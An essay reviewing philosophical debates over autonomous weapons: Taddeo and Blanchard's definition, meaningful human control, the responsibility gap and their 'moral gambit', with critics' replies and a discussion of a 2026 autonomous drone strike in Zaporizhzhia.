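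A better definition may not be enough to support regulation. In *On the Definition of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Koniar (2024) argues that no definition that could do so has come from either of two approaches, one based on the relation between people and machines and the other on how complex a machine's decisions are. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition draws on both approaches.

### Autonomy and human control

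The definition ends by allowing for a human in, on or out of the loop. A human in the loop approves each attack, a human on the loop watches and can step in, and with a human out of the loop, nobody does either. Taddeo and Blanchard treat these as ways of using an autonomous weapon. The weapon's autonomy depends on what it can do without help, not on how much control people keep over it. A gun turret that can find, choose and shoot down drones unaided is just as autonomous when its crew approve every shot as when they leave it running overnight.

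The French definition treats autonomy and control as opposites. Treating them as separate lets a government decide how much control it requires, whatever machines become able to do. The government can decide this before a fully autonomous weapon appears, so Russia's 2017 argument that these weapons were too poorly understood to restrict in advance does not justify delay.

Taddeo still requires, at minimum, that someone can unplug the system in time. In her interview with Sutcliffe, she also asks whether staff have enough training to notice when it is making a mistake, and enough time and freedom to intervene. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* uses a standard from the campaign group Article 36 that focuses on the earlier decision to use force. Under this standard, people must make that decision deliberately, with enough time and data.

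Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, also examine how people design the weapon and prepare to use it. Their first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the morally relevant facts and to the reasons of the people who design and use it. If there are children at the target, the system must detect them, and the attack must change accordingly. They describe a program that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies only because most of the wolves stood in snow. The program was tracking the snow, so it would have misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf.

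Their other condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to realise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even if everyone means well.

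The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same weapon. A commander who sends a drone against a warship in an empty sea, knowing exactly what the drone can do, may satisfy both tracking and tracing, but the drone fails Taddeo's test if nobody can call it off. Conversely, a weapon that recognises its targets by the snow around them might pass her test if its crew can switch it off and catches its mistakes. Her test is easier to check, but it depends on people noticing errors, which becomes harder as weapons get faster. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that having a person in the loop achieves little if that person only presses a button by reflex when a light comes on.

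### The responsibility gap

Chapter 7 of the book is about who can accept moral responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does. Taddeo and Blanchard had already worked out an answer in a second 2022 paper. They start from the classic view that people deserve blame for an outcome only if they intended it, caused it, understood its likely effects and had a choice. They set choice aside as a general question about free will. The other three conditions are hard to meet when a weapon does something nobody foresaw. The officer who launched it helped cause the result, but did not intend it and could not have weighed it beforehand.

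This responsibility gap arises when a weapon works as its makers built it but still does something that nobody could have anticipated. If the weapon instead fails because of a fault that its makers should have found, they were negligent and ordinary blame applies.

The philosopher Isaac Taylor argues that the organisations behind an autonomous weapon should be held responsible as groups. Taddeo and Blanchard reply that a group deserves blame only if its members share an intention, and the many contractors and officers involved may not know what the whole network is doing. Blaming an organisation also lets individuals escape responsibility, which the Nuremberg judges wanted to prevent. Others would hold a senior office-holder responsible, but that person might become a scapegoat, blamed for their rank rather than for any decision they made.

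A second proposal is to assign responsibility along the chain of command. Military law already holds commanders responsible for crimes by subordinates under their effective control, if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to act. One reason is that commanders have more information. With autonomous weapons, however, a technician may understand the risks better than a general, because reports lose detail as they move up the chain. Better reporting could solve that problem, but it would not give a commander control over behaviour that nobody can predict. The 2022 paper therefore casts doubt on the book's "linear" approach for weapons.

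Taddeo and Blanchard also argue that Floridi's faultless responsibility, the basis of the book's "radial" approach, is incomplete when applied to autonomous weapons. Secrecy can make it impossible to reconstruct who contributed what, and an approach that avoids blame offers victims little redress.

### The moral gambit

Taddeo and Blanchard propose a *moral gambit*, in which the people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon accept moral responsibility in advance for whatever it does, including harm they never intended. They do so knowing that the weapon may behave unpredictably, and after taking every precaution they can. Taddeo and Blanchard permit the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because lethal ones put other people's lives at stake.

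Acceptance must be voluntary. It is unfair to impose blame on someone for an act nobody could foresee, so the person must choose to take responsibility. Ordering them to accept it would make them a scapegoat. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate ownership of a decision with a similar example, in which someone settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person has chosen to rely on chance and cannot blame the coin. Voluntary acceptance is, however, hard to achieve in an army. Officers' consent means little if declining the gambit damages their careers, but if they can decline without penalty, the army may have weapons that nobody will deploy.

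The paper makes eight recommendations to support the people who take the gambit:

1. Buy weapons whose AI models people can interpret directly, and not ones that need a separate explanation afterwards.
2. Assess which features make the weapon's choice of targets unpredictable, and work to reduce them.
3. Ensure that the people who decide on its use understand both the technology and the theatre of operation.
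4. Give them a traceable record of how the weapon was developed and bought.
5. Justify each decision to use it, or not to use it, by weighing risks, benefits and military necessity.
6. Reduce the risk of accidental deaths, for example with a remote off switch.
7. Set up a process for identifying mistakes and compensating for them, without cancelling anyone's personal blame.
8. Audit the weapon and the way the institution buys and deploys it.

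Most of these measures make acceptance fairer by giving people better information. The paper leaves open how much risk of accidental death is acceptable, which someone taking the gambit would need to know.

Wood (2024), replying to Taylor rather than Taddeo, argues that in almost all cases one or more people are obviously responsible for deploying a weapon and for everything that follows. The example of a drunk driver supports him, since a driver who is too drunk to steer at the moment of the crash is still responsible for having chosen to drink. If launching a weapon known to be unpredictable is similar, the officer is responsible even without volunteering to accept responsibility. Taddeo and Blanchard could answer that the driver was reckless, whereas an officer may have taken every precaution. Wood's view is therefore most convincing for careless launches, so the gambit would be needed,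 if at all, only when the officer has been careful.

### Too little punishment or too much caution

The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski has two objections to the gambit, both addressed to the 2022 paper rather than the book. He argues first that responsibility is incomplete if the people who lose a gambit face no consequences, and that armies rarely punish their own members.

His main example is an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. It killed ten civilians: the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi, two other adults and seven children. The Pentagon first said the strike had prevented an Islamic State attack, then admitted in September that it was a mistake. An investigation found no violation of law. Two senior commanders recommended that nobody be punished, and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, agreed. Chomanski blames the structure of military justice, citing an Amnesty International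 report on Afghanistan. The American system relied heavily on soldiers' own accounts, and commanders decided whether cases went to trial, even when their own conduct might be in question.

The Kabul strike did not involve an autonomous weapon, which strengthens the objection. If an army disciplines nobody when people chose the target, it is unlikely to be stricter when software chose it. Chomanski accepts that an officer's conscience and blame from outsiders still matter. But the paper relies on institutions to make the gambit work, and its recommendations include no independent body that could force a reluctant army to act.

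Chomanski's second objection is that real penalties might make officers too cautious. He compares these officers to US Food and Drug Administration officials, who face blame for approving a dangerous drug but little for delaying a useful one. An officer might leave an autonomous weapon in storage while an audit finishes, even if using it would save civilians. He also cites research on United Nations peacekeepers, who rarely use force to protect civilians, partly because they fear penalties for acting more than for failing to act.

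Taddeo and Blanchard's recommendations offer part of an answer, because they require a justification for not using a weapon as well as for using one. But an institution cannot enforce that requirement very strictly if officers must remain free to refuse the gambit. Chomanski does not want to abandon the idea, and asks for research on whether wrongly using these weapons matters more than wrongly withholding them. Taddeo addresses neither objection in her interview with Sutcliffe or on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, both of which discuss the book.

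### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had been operating autonomously. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators directed the drone to the petrol station, and software trained to recognise propane tanks chose the final target. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching that target.

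The evidence comes mostly from Ukrainian officials and experts. Meduza reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside. Experts who examined the code on one said it showed which kinds of target the drone could recognise. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, writes that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Taddeo dates the first reported use of a fully autonomous weapon to Libya in 2021.

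Taddeo and Blanchard's definition covers the drone, even though people chose the petrol station. The 2018 British definition would exclude it, since nobody suggests that it understood its commander's intent. China's would probably exclude it too, because although nobody could stop the drone, there is no sign that it kept learning or would have attacked indiscriminately. The drone fails Taddeo's test of control because it had no antenna, so even a well-trained operator who saw it going wrong could have done nothing.

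But the strike is a poor example of a responsibility gap. The drone crashed on its way to a target, and deaths were a foreseeable result of sending explosives to a petrol station in a city with no way to recall them. Wood's answer fits this case, because the people who ordered and launched the attack are responsible for it.

The drone is harder to classify. Taddeo and Blanchard call a weapon lethal if its users deploy it to kill or permanently injure people, and they count destroying equipment as a non-lethal purpose. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) says the targets were fuel canisters, not civilians, though he thinks treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. If he is right about the purpose, the drone was non-lethal under Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, even though it killed three people.

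That label would not make the strike permissible. The gambit requires anyone who takes it to reduce the risk of accidental deaths as far as possible, and this attack used a drone that could not be stopped, near people and fuel. A non-lethal weapon could pass in easier conditions, for example if a trained officer volunteered to send a drone with an off switch against an unstaffed radar in open country. A drone sent to destroy a tank is a harder case, because its purpose is to destroy equipment but it will probably kill the crew if it works. The gambit could cover most anti-vehicle weapons if only the stated purpose counts, but it covers little beyond unoccupied equipment if purpose includes deaths that the user knows will follow. Taddeo and Blanchard say that the conditions of deployment matter as well as the purpose, which favours the stricter reading, but they do not discuss the tank crew.

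## The case against lethal autonomous weapons, and how the book has been received

The moral gambit covers only non-lethal weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard explain in their 2022 paper on responsibility why they refuse it for lethal ones. Iraj Abid's Modern Diplomacy review confirms that the book reaches the same conclusion, and that it appeals to distinction and the moral equality of combatants. In the paper, the argument runs as follows:

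1. An army may use an autonomous weapon only if someone can take meaningful moral responsibility for the harm it does.
2. Nobody can foresee everything a lethal autonomous weapon will do when it identifies, selects and attacks people.
3. Anyone who deploys one is therefore gambling with other people's lives.
4. If those people are non-combatants, the principle of distinction forbids the gamble.
5. If they are combatants, necessity and the moral equality of combatants forbid it.
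6. Lethal autonomous weapons are therefore impermissible.

The first premise rests on Taddeo and Blanchard's view that war is not morally sound without this kind of responsibility, rather than on just war theory. They agree with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who holds that the least we owe our enemies is for someone to accept responsibility for their deaths. Taddeo and Blanchard say in a note that they are not claiming an army needs this kind of responsibility to comply with just war theory or the law.

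### Non-combatants and combatants

Taddeo and Blanchard treat the fourth premise as straightforward, because the principle of distinction protects non-combatants from attack at all times. But ordinary weapons also kill non-combatants by mistake. Soldiers sometimes shoot a farmer they took for a fighter, yet just war theory doesn't ban rifles. Supporting the premise requires a reason to treat a machine's mistakes differently, and the predictability problem offers one. A gunner knows roughly how far shells scatter and can keep them away from a village, but nobody can set a similar limit on what a learning system might mistake for a soldier.

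The paper accepts that limits on range and payload can contain some of this unpredictability. A weapon with a small charge and a short range, released where there are no civilians, would hardly threaten the principle of distinction, so the case against it has to rest on what it does to combatants.

Many just war theorists hold that soldiers give up their right not to be killed, in which case it might not matter whether a person or a machine kills them. Taddeo and Blanchard grant this loss of rights for the sake of argument, but reply that there are still limits on how an army may kill soldiers. They draw on Michael Skerker and colleagues, who describe an implicit contract in which soldiers on each side give up immunity on condition that the enemy follows norms that balance military advantage against suffering. The terms are the same for both sides, whichever has the just cause, which theorists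 call the moral equality of combatants. One of the norms forbids killing in a wanton or cavalier way. Taddeo and Blanchard infer that soldiers accept only intentional killing, so an army breaks the contract if enemy soldiers die because a machine did something unforeseen.

In one of Sparrow's examples, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. They accepted the risk of attack while they were fighting, but not while they were trying to surrender.

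A soldier killed by a stray shell is a harder case for Taddeo and Blanchard. Nobody aimed at him, but few people would say the gunners wronged him if they fired at a legitimate target with reasonable care. If soldiers accept that risk, it is unclear why they would reject a similar risk from a carefully tested machine. A norm against careless killing is easier to defend than a requirement that every killing be intentional, but an officer who has taken every precaution does not violate that norm.

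Taddeo and Blanchard consider one possible exception, based on necessity. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that in a "supreme emergency", when a community's survival is at stake, it may use means that the rules otherwise forbid. Taddeo and Blanchard concede that such an emergency could make lethal autonomous weapons necessary, though using them would still breach moral equality. They doubt that this would happen often, because such emergencies are rare. They also seem to think that these weapons make decisions so much faster than people that an army would seldom need them against human soldiers. That second reason is weaker if the enemy also has autonomous weapons. A country might then need equally fast weapons to survive, but if it used them only against the enemy's machines, they would count as non-lethal under Taddeo and Blanchard's definition.

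### Whether these weapons make war more likely

Many opponents of autonomous weapons also argue from *jus ad bellum*. They fear that governments will go to war more readily if they can send machines instead of soldiers. In a separate paper, Blanchard and Taddeo call this a pressing concern but reject it as a just war objection.

One version of the objection appeals to proportionality. If machines make each war less harmful, governments may fight more wars, and the total harm may rise. Blanchard and Taddeo reply that nobody can calculate this in advance. In an invented example, a state would fight ten wars with soldiers, each killing 1,000 people, or fifteen with machines, each killing 500. The machines would reduce total deaths from 10,000 to 7,500, but if they led to 25 wars, deaths would rise to 12,500. Choosing between these forecasts requires knowing how each war affects the length and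 severity of the next, and Walzer had already argued that no general rule exists for that. Some harms also cannot be counted in deaths, such as the loss of dignity if a machine makes the decision to kill.

Blanchard and Taddeo add that both supporters and opponents of these weapons confuse proportionality with precision. A small blast radius makes a weapon precise, but an army can use a precise weapon in a war whose aims don't justify its harms. New weapons also change what war is. Drones, for instance, let one side fight without physical risk, which challenged the old idea of war as a contest. Counts of wars from before and after such a change may therefore not be comparable.

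The other version appeals to last resort. The roboticist Noel Sharkey argues that the prospect of soldiers coming home in body bags is one of the main restraints on governments. Peter Asaro, another critic of military robots, fears that leaders will find it easier to take an unwilling democracy into war. Blanchard and Taddeo answer that leaders must try reasonable alternatives first whatever weapons they have, and that a leader's failure to do so is unjust but doesn't make the weapon unjust.

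This answer is less useful to a government deciding whether to build the weapon, which can reasonably ask whether having it will tempt later leaders to use force. Blanchard and Taddeo partly accept the point. They cite NATO's campaign in Kosovo, where NATO protected its forces by bombing from high altitude. Walzer thinks this shifted too much of the risk onto civilians, and critics have also said that NATO did not go to war as a last resort.

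On the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Taddeo repeated that nobody can really say how autonomous weapons will affect decisions to go to war. Deverell had made a similar point about the claim that AI will cause escalation. He thought the risk was real, but that AI might equally deter war, as nuclear weapons seem to have done.

Taddeo and Blanchard forbid lethal autonomous weapons because nobody can fully predict what the weapons will do, but they do not object to autonomous weapons on the ground that nobody can predict their effect on the frequency of war. One possible justification for this difference is that a particular officer launches a weapon and can answer for it, whereas nobody in particular answers for how often wars happen. But misjudging the effect on the frequency of war could lead to far more deaths than one weapon's mistake.

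### Sharing the risk fairly

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, a reply to Sparrow published some years before Taddeo and Blanchard's paper, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend lethal autonomous weapons from within just war theory. In their view, the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, not whether someone is responsible for every death.

Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons with bridges. Engineers build a bridge to withstand specified loads, temperatures and earthquakes, and Simpson and Müller call the required reliability its *tolerance level*. If a flood expected only once in 300 years destroys the bridge, the deaths are nobody's fault, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere. Regulators would set a tolerance level for autonomous weapons too, and would be to blame if they failed to. Engineers would be to blame if they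 built a weapon below the required standard, and commanders if they used it outside its limits. Some killings of non-combatants could still be nobody's fault.

Simpson and Müller require that the weapon pose less risk to non-combatants than an all-human army would, and that this risk be as low as technology allows. To show that this is fair, they extend an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death.

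| Policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 |
| Cut everyone's risk to 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Cut the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, but raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Remove the risk for 10 million people and cut it to 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |
| Cut everyone's risk to 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Raising the risk for a million people is objectionable even though only 11 people die, because that group faces five times its original risk for everyone else's benefit. Removing the risk for half the population is unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons would resemble the second case, since the attacker's soldiers would face no risk and non-combatants on the other side would face less than before. An equal reduction for everyone would be fairer, but these weapons cannot provide it.

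If Simpson and Müller are right, some mistaken killings of non-combatants are tolerable, and Taddeo and Blanchard's fourth premise is too strict. Taddeo's best answer is again the predictability problem. An army cannot measure the risk to non-combatants as easily as engineers can measure loads and estimate floods. Simpson and Müller themselves call it a "deep and difficult question" whether the risk would be lower.

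They did expect some weapons to meet their conditions, such as those used underwater, in space or in air-to-air combat. They also imagined machines that could stop Russian armour and artillery from crossing into eastern Ukraine. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 fell far short of these conditions, because launching explosives at propane tanks in a city did not keep the risk as low as possible. Moffett reports that the United Nations and the Red Cross have since warned that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" on autonomous attacks against people.

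Simpson and Müller say less in response to the argument about combatants, since they assume that combatants have no complaint against being killed. They expect the feeling that death by robot is uniquely horrible or disrespectful to fade as robots become familiar, and point out that artillery no longer seems a disrespectful way to kill. Familiarity may remove revulsion, but it wouldn't make careless killing acceptable, which is what Taddeo and Blanchard's contract forbids. The comparison with artillery is still awkward for Taddeo and Blanchard, because gunners often kill soldiers they never individually chose to kill.

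Simpson and Müller conclude that governments should regulate these weapons rather than ban them. They do not claim to have shown that the weapons are permissible overall, because their two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. They take seriously the worry that such weapons make war too likely, but do not resolve it.

### When the machine outperforms people

In the thought experiment, Deverell assumes that the weapon's reliability is already known. If each of its three steps is 99% reliable and the steps are independent, about 30 in every 1,000 engagements go wrong, since 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 is about 0.97. Independence makes little difference within a single engagement, because even if all the failures coincided, the success rate would rise only to 99%.

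Independence between errors matters more across engagements. Different human crews tend to make different mistakes. But if an enemy found a decoy that worked, a thousand drones running the same software could all be fooled by it on the same day, a danger that an average error rate doesn't measure.

If a human crew would get 50 engagements in 1,000 wrong, using the weapon would prevent 20 bad strikes, and Deverell asked why an army shouldn't use it. Taddeo didn't answer this directly on the podcast. She replied to his wider worry about paralysis by saying that armies had so far adopted AI faster than the public could debate it or governments could regulate it.

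In their 2022 paper, Taddeo and Blanchard say that the problem for combatants is the manner of killing, which they think is wrong because the weapon may kill someone whom nobody meant to kill. They condemn lethal weapons "insofar as" their choice of targets is unpredictable, so their argument would not apply to a weapon whose choices people could fully foresee. Abid's account of the book includes a broader objection, that handing life-and-death decisions to machines raises doubts about legitimacy however sophisticated the machines are, which would apply even to a perfect weapon.

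The argument from unpredictability is therefore mainly about killings that nobody chose. A soldier who shoots the wrong person has at least decided to shoot that person, but when an autonomous weapon picks the wrong target, perhaps nobody has decided to attack that target. Taddeo has to hold that this difference can matter more than having 20 fewer bad strikes.

The contract between soldiers may support Deverell. Soldiers who agreed on terms before a war would have good reason to prefer the weapon that was less likely to kill them after they surrendered. Taddeo and Blanchard could reply that soldiers also want someone to answer for their deaths, but soldiers would have to accept a greater risk of wrongful death to get that accountability. Taddeo's case is much stronger while nobody can establish the error rate in battle, and Deverell said that the weapon he described was conceivable but did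 not yet exist.

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller also expects autonomous weapons to target more accurately than people. *Countering the humans vs AWS narrative and the inevitable accountability gaps* (2025), a reply to him, points out that an accident with such a weapon falls outside the definitions of war crimes if nobody had the intent or knowledge they require. A lower error rate would mean fewer such accidents, but a court still couldn't convict anyone for those that happened.

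In *Robot warfare*, Madock (2024) takes the argument about outcomes to an extreme. He imagines two states that agree to settle a war by sending only machines to fight in an area with no civilians, and to accept the result. Nobody dies, yet Madock argues that Sparrow's theory and others like it would still forbid the weapons, so those theories must be wrong. This objection doesn't defeat Taddeo and Blanchard's argument, because machines deployed only to destroy other machines are non-lethal under their definition, so the moral gambit could cover them. Madock doesn't recommend deploying autonomous weapons. He wants philosophers to look harder for what makes their use wrong, and thinks that preventing human suffering matters most.

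### Reviews and responses

The only full review of the book so far appears to be one from March 2026 by Abid, a researcher at the Center for International Strategic Studies Sindh in Pakistan. Journals of military ethics, philosophy and international relations do not seem to have reviewed it yet. Abid thinks the book succeeds in connecting the technical literature on AI with just war theory and defence practice. She also notes that it gives priority to principles over detailed case studies, and that Taddeo says it isn't an introductory text.

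The lack of case studies matters because much of Taddeo's argument depends on how conditions apply to particular weapons, such as a drone sent against a crewed tank.

The endorsements are more positive but less informative. On the bookseller Booktopia's sales page, Luciano Floridi calls the book "groundbreaking" and Dennis Broeders, a professor of security and technology at Leiden University, praises its "fresh and innovative thinking". Floridi is hardly neutral, since he has often written with Taddeo and the book builds on his ideas.

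Deverell, who spent 40 years in the army, called the book "a very valuable contribution" on the podcast and liked its division of AI into three uses. But he said people discuss the risks of using AI in defence far more than the risks of not using it, whereas in health care they discuss both. He warned that a 50-year debate would leave democracies extremely vulnerable, and Taddeo agreed that democracies did not have even ten years. She still wanted more than government policy, because a policy lacks the democratic legitimacy of a law. Deverell was less sure that new laws were necessary, and she accepted that much of the work lay in applying existing ones.

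Academic responses have so far dealt mainly with the papers behind the book. For instance, Chomanski questions in *A Moral Bind?* (2023) whether armies would punish officers who lose the moral gambit.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, raises a more general challenge in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, an essay published in Ethics & International Affairs in September 2026. She argues that work on military AI concentrates on building responsibility into designs, policies and the requirements for each stage of a system's life. She thinks this work is important but mostly serves legal compliance, and that talk of "responsible AI" can empty ethics of its content. For Schwarz, responsibility is a relationship between people, in which those affected by force count as human beings and not as data points. In *On the new demise of ethics*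 (2025), she had already written that ethics has "taken a leave of absence" from militaries that increasingly depend on AI.

Schwarz is criticising a whole field, but Taddeo's life-cycle method is the kind of work she describes. Taddeo agrees that obeying the law is not enough, and she treats soldiers as more than data points by refusing to let anyone gamble with their lives. Her moral gambit also requires people to accept blame personally, as a judgement on their character. In describing it, she says less about what they owe to the people they harm, beyond a process for redress.

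Schwarz would ask whether what people are doing now is likely to lead to "a more violent future", instead of asking how to make weapons legally compliant. Blanchard and Taddeo answer that nobody can calculate this in advance, at least for autonomous weapons. Schwarz's question is still hard to set aside, because governments that buy these weapons are already assuming an answer.
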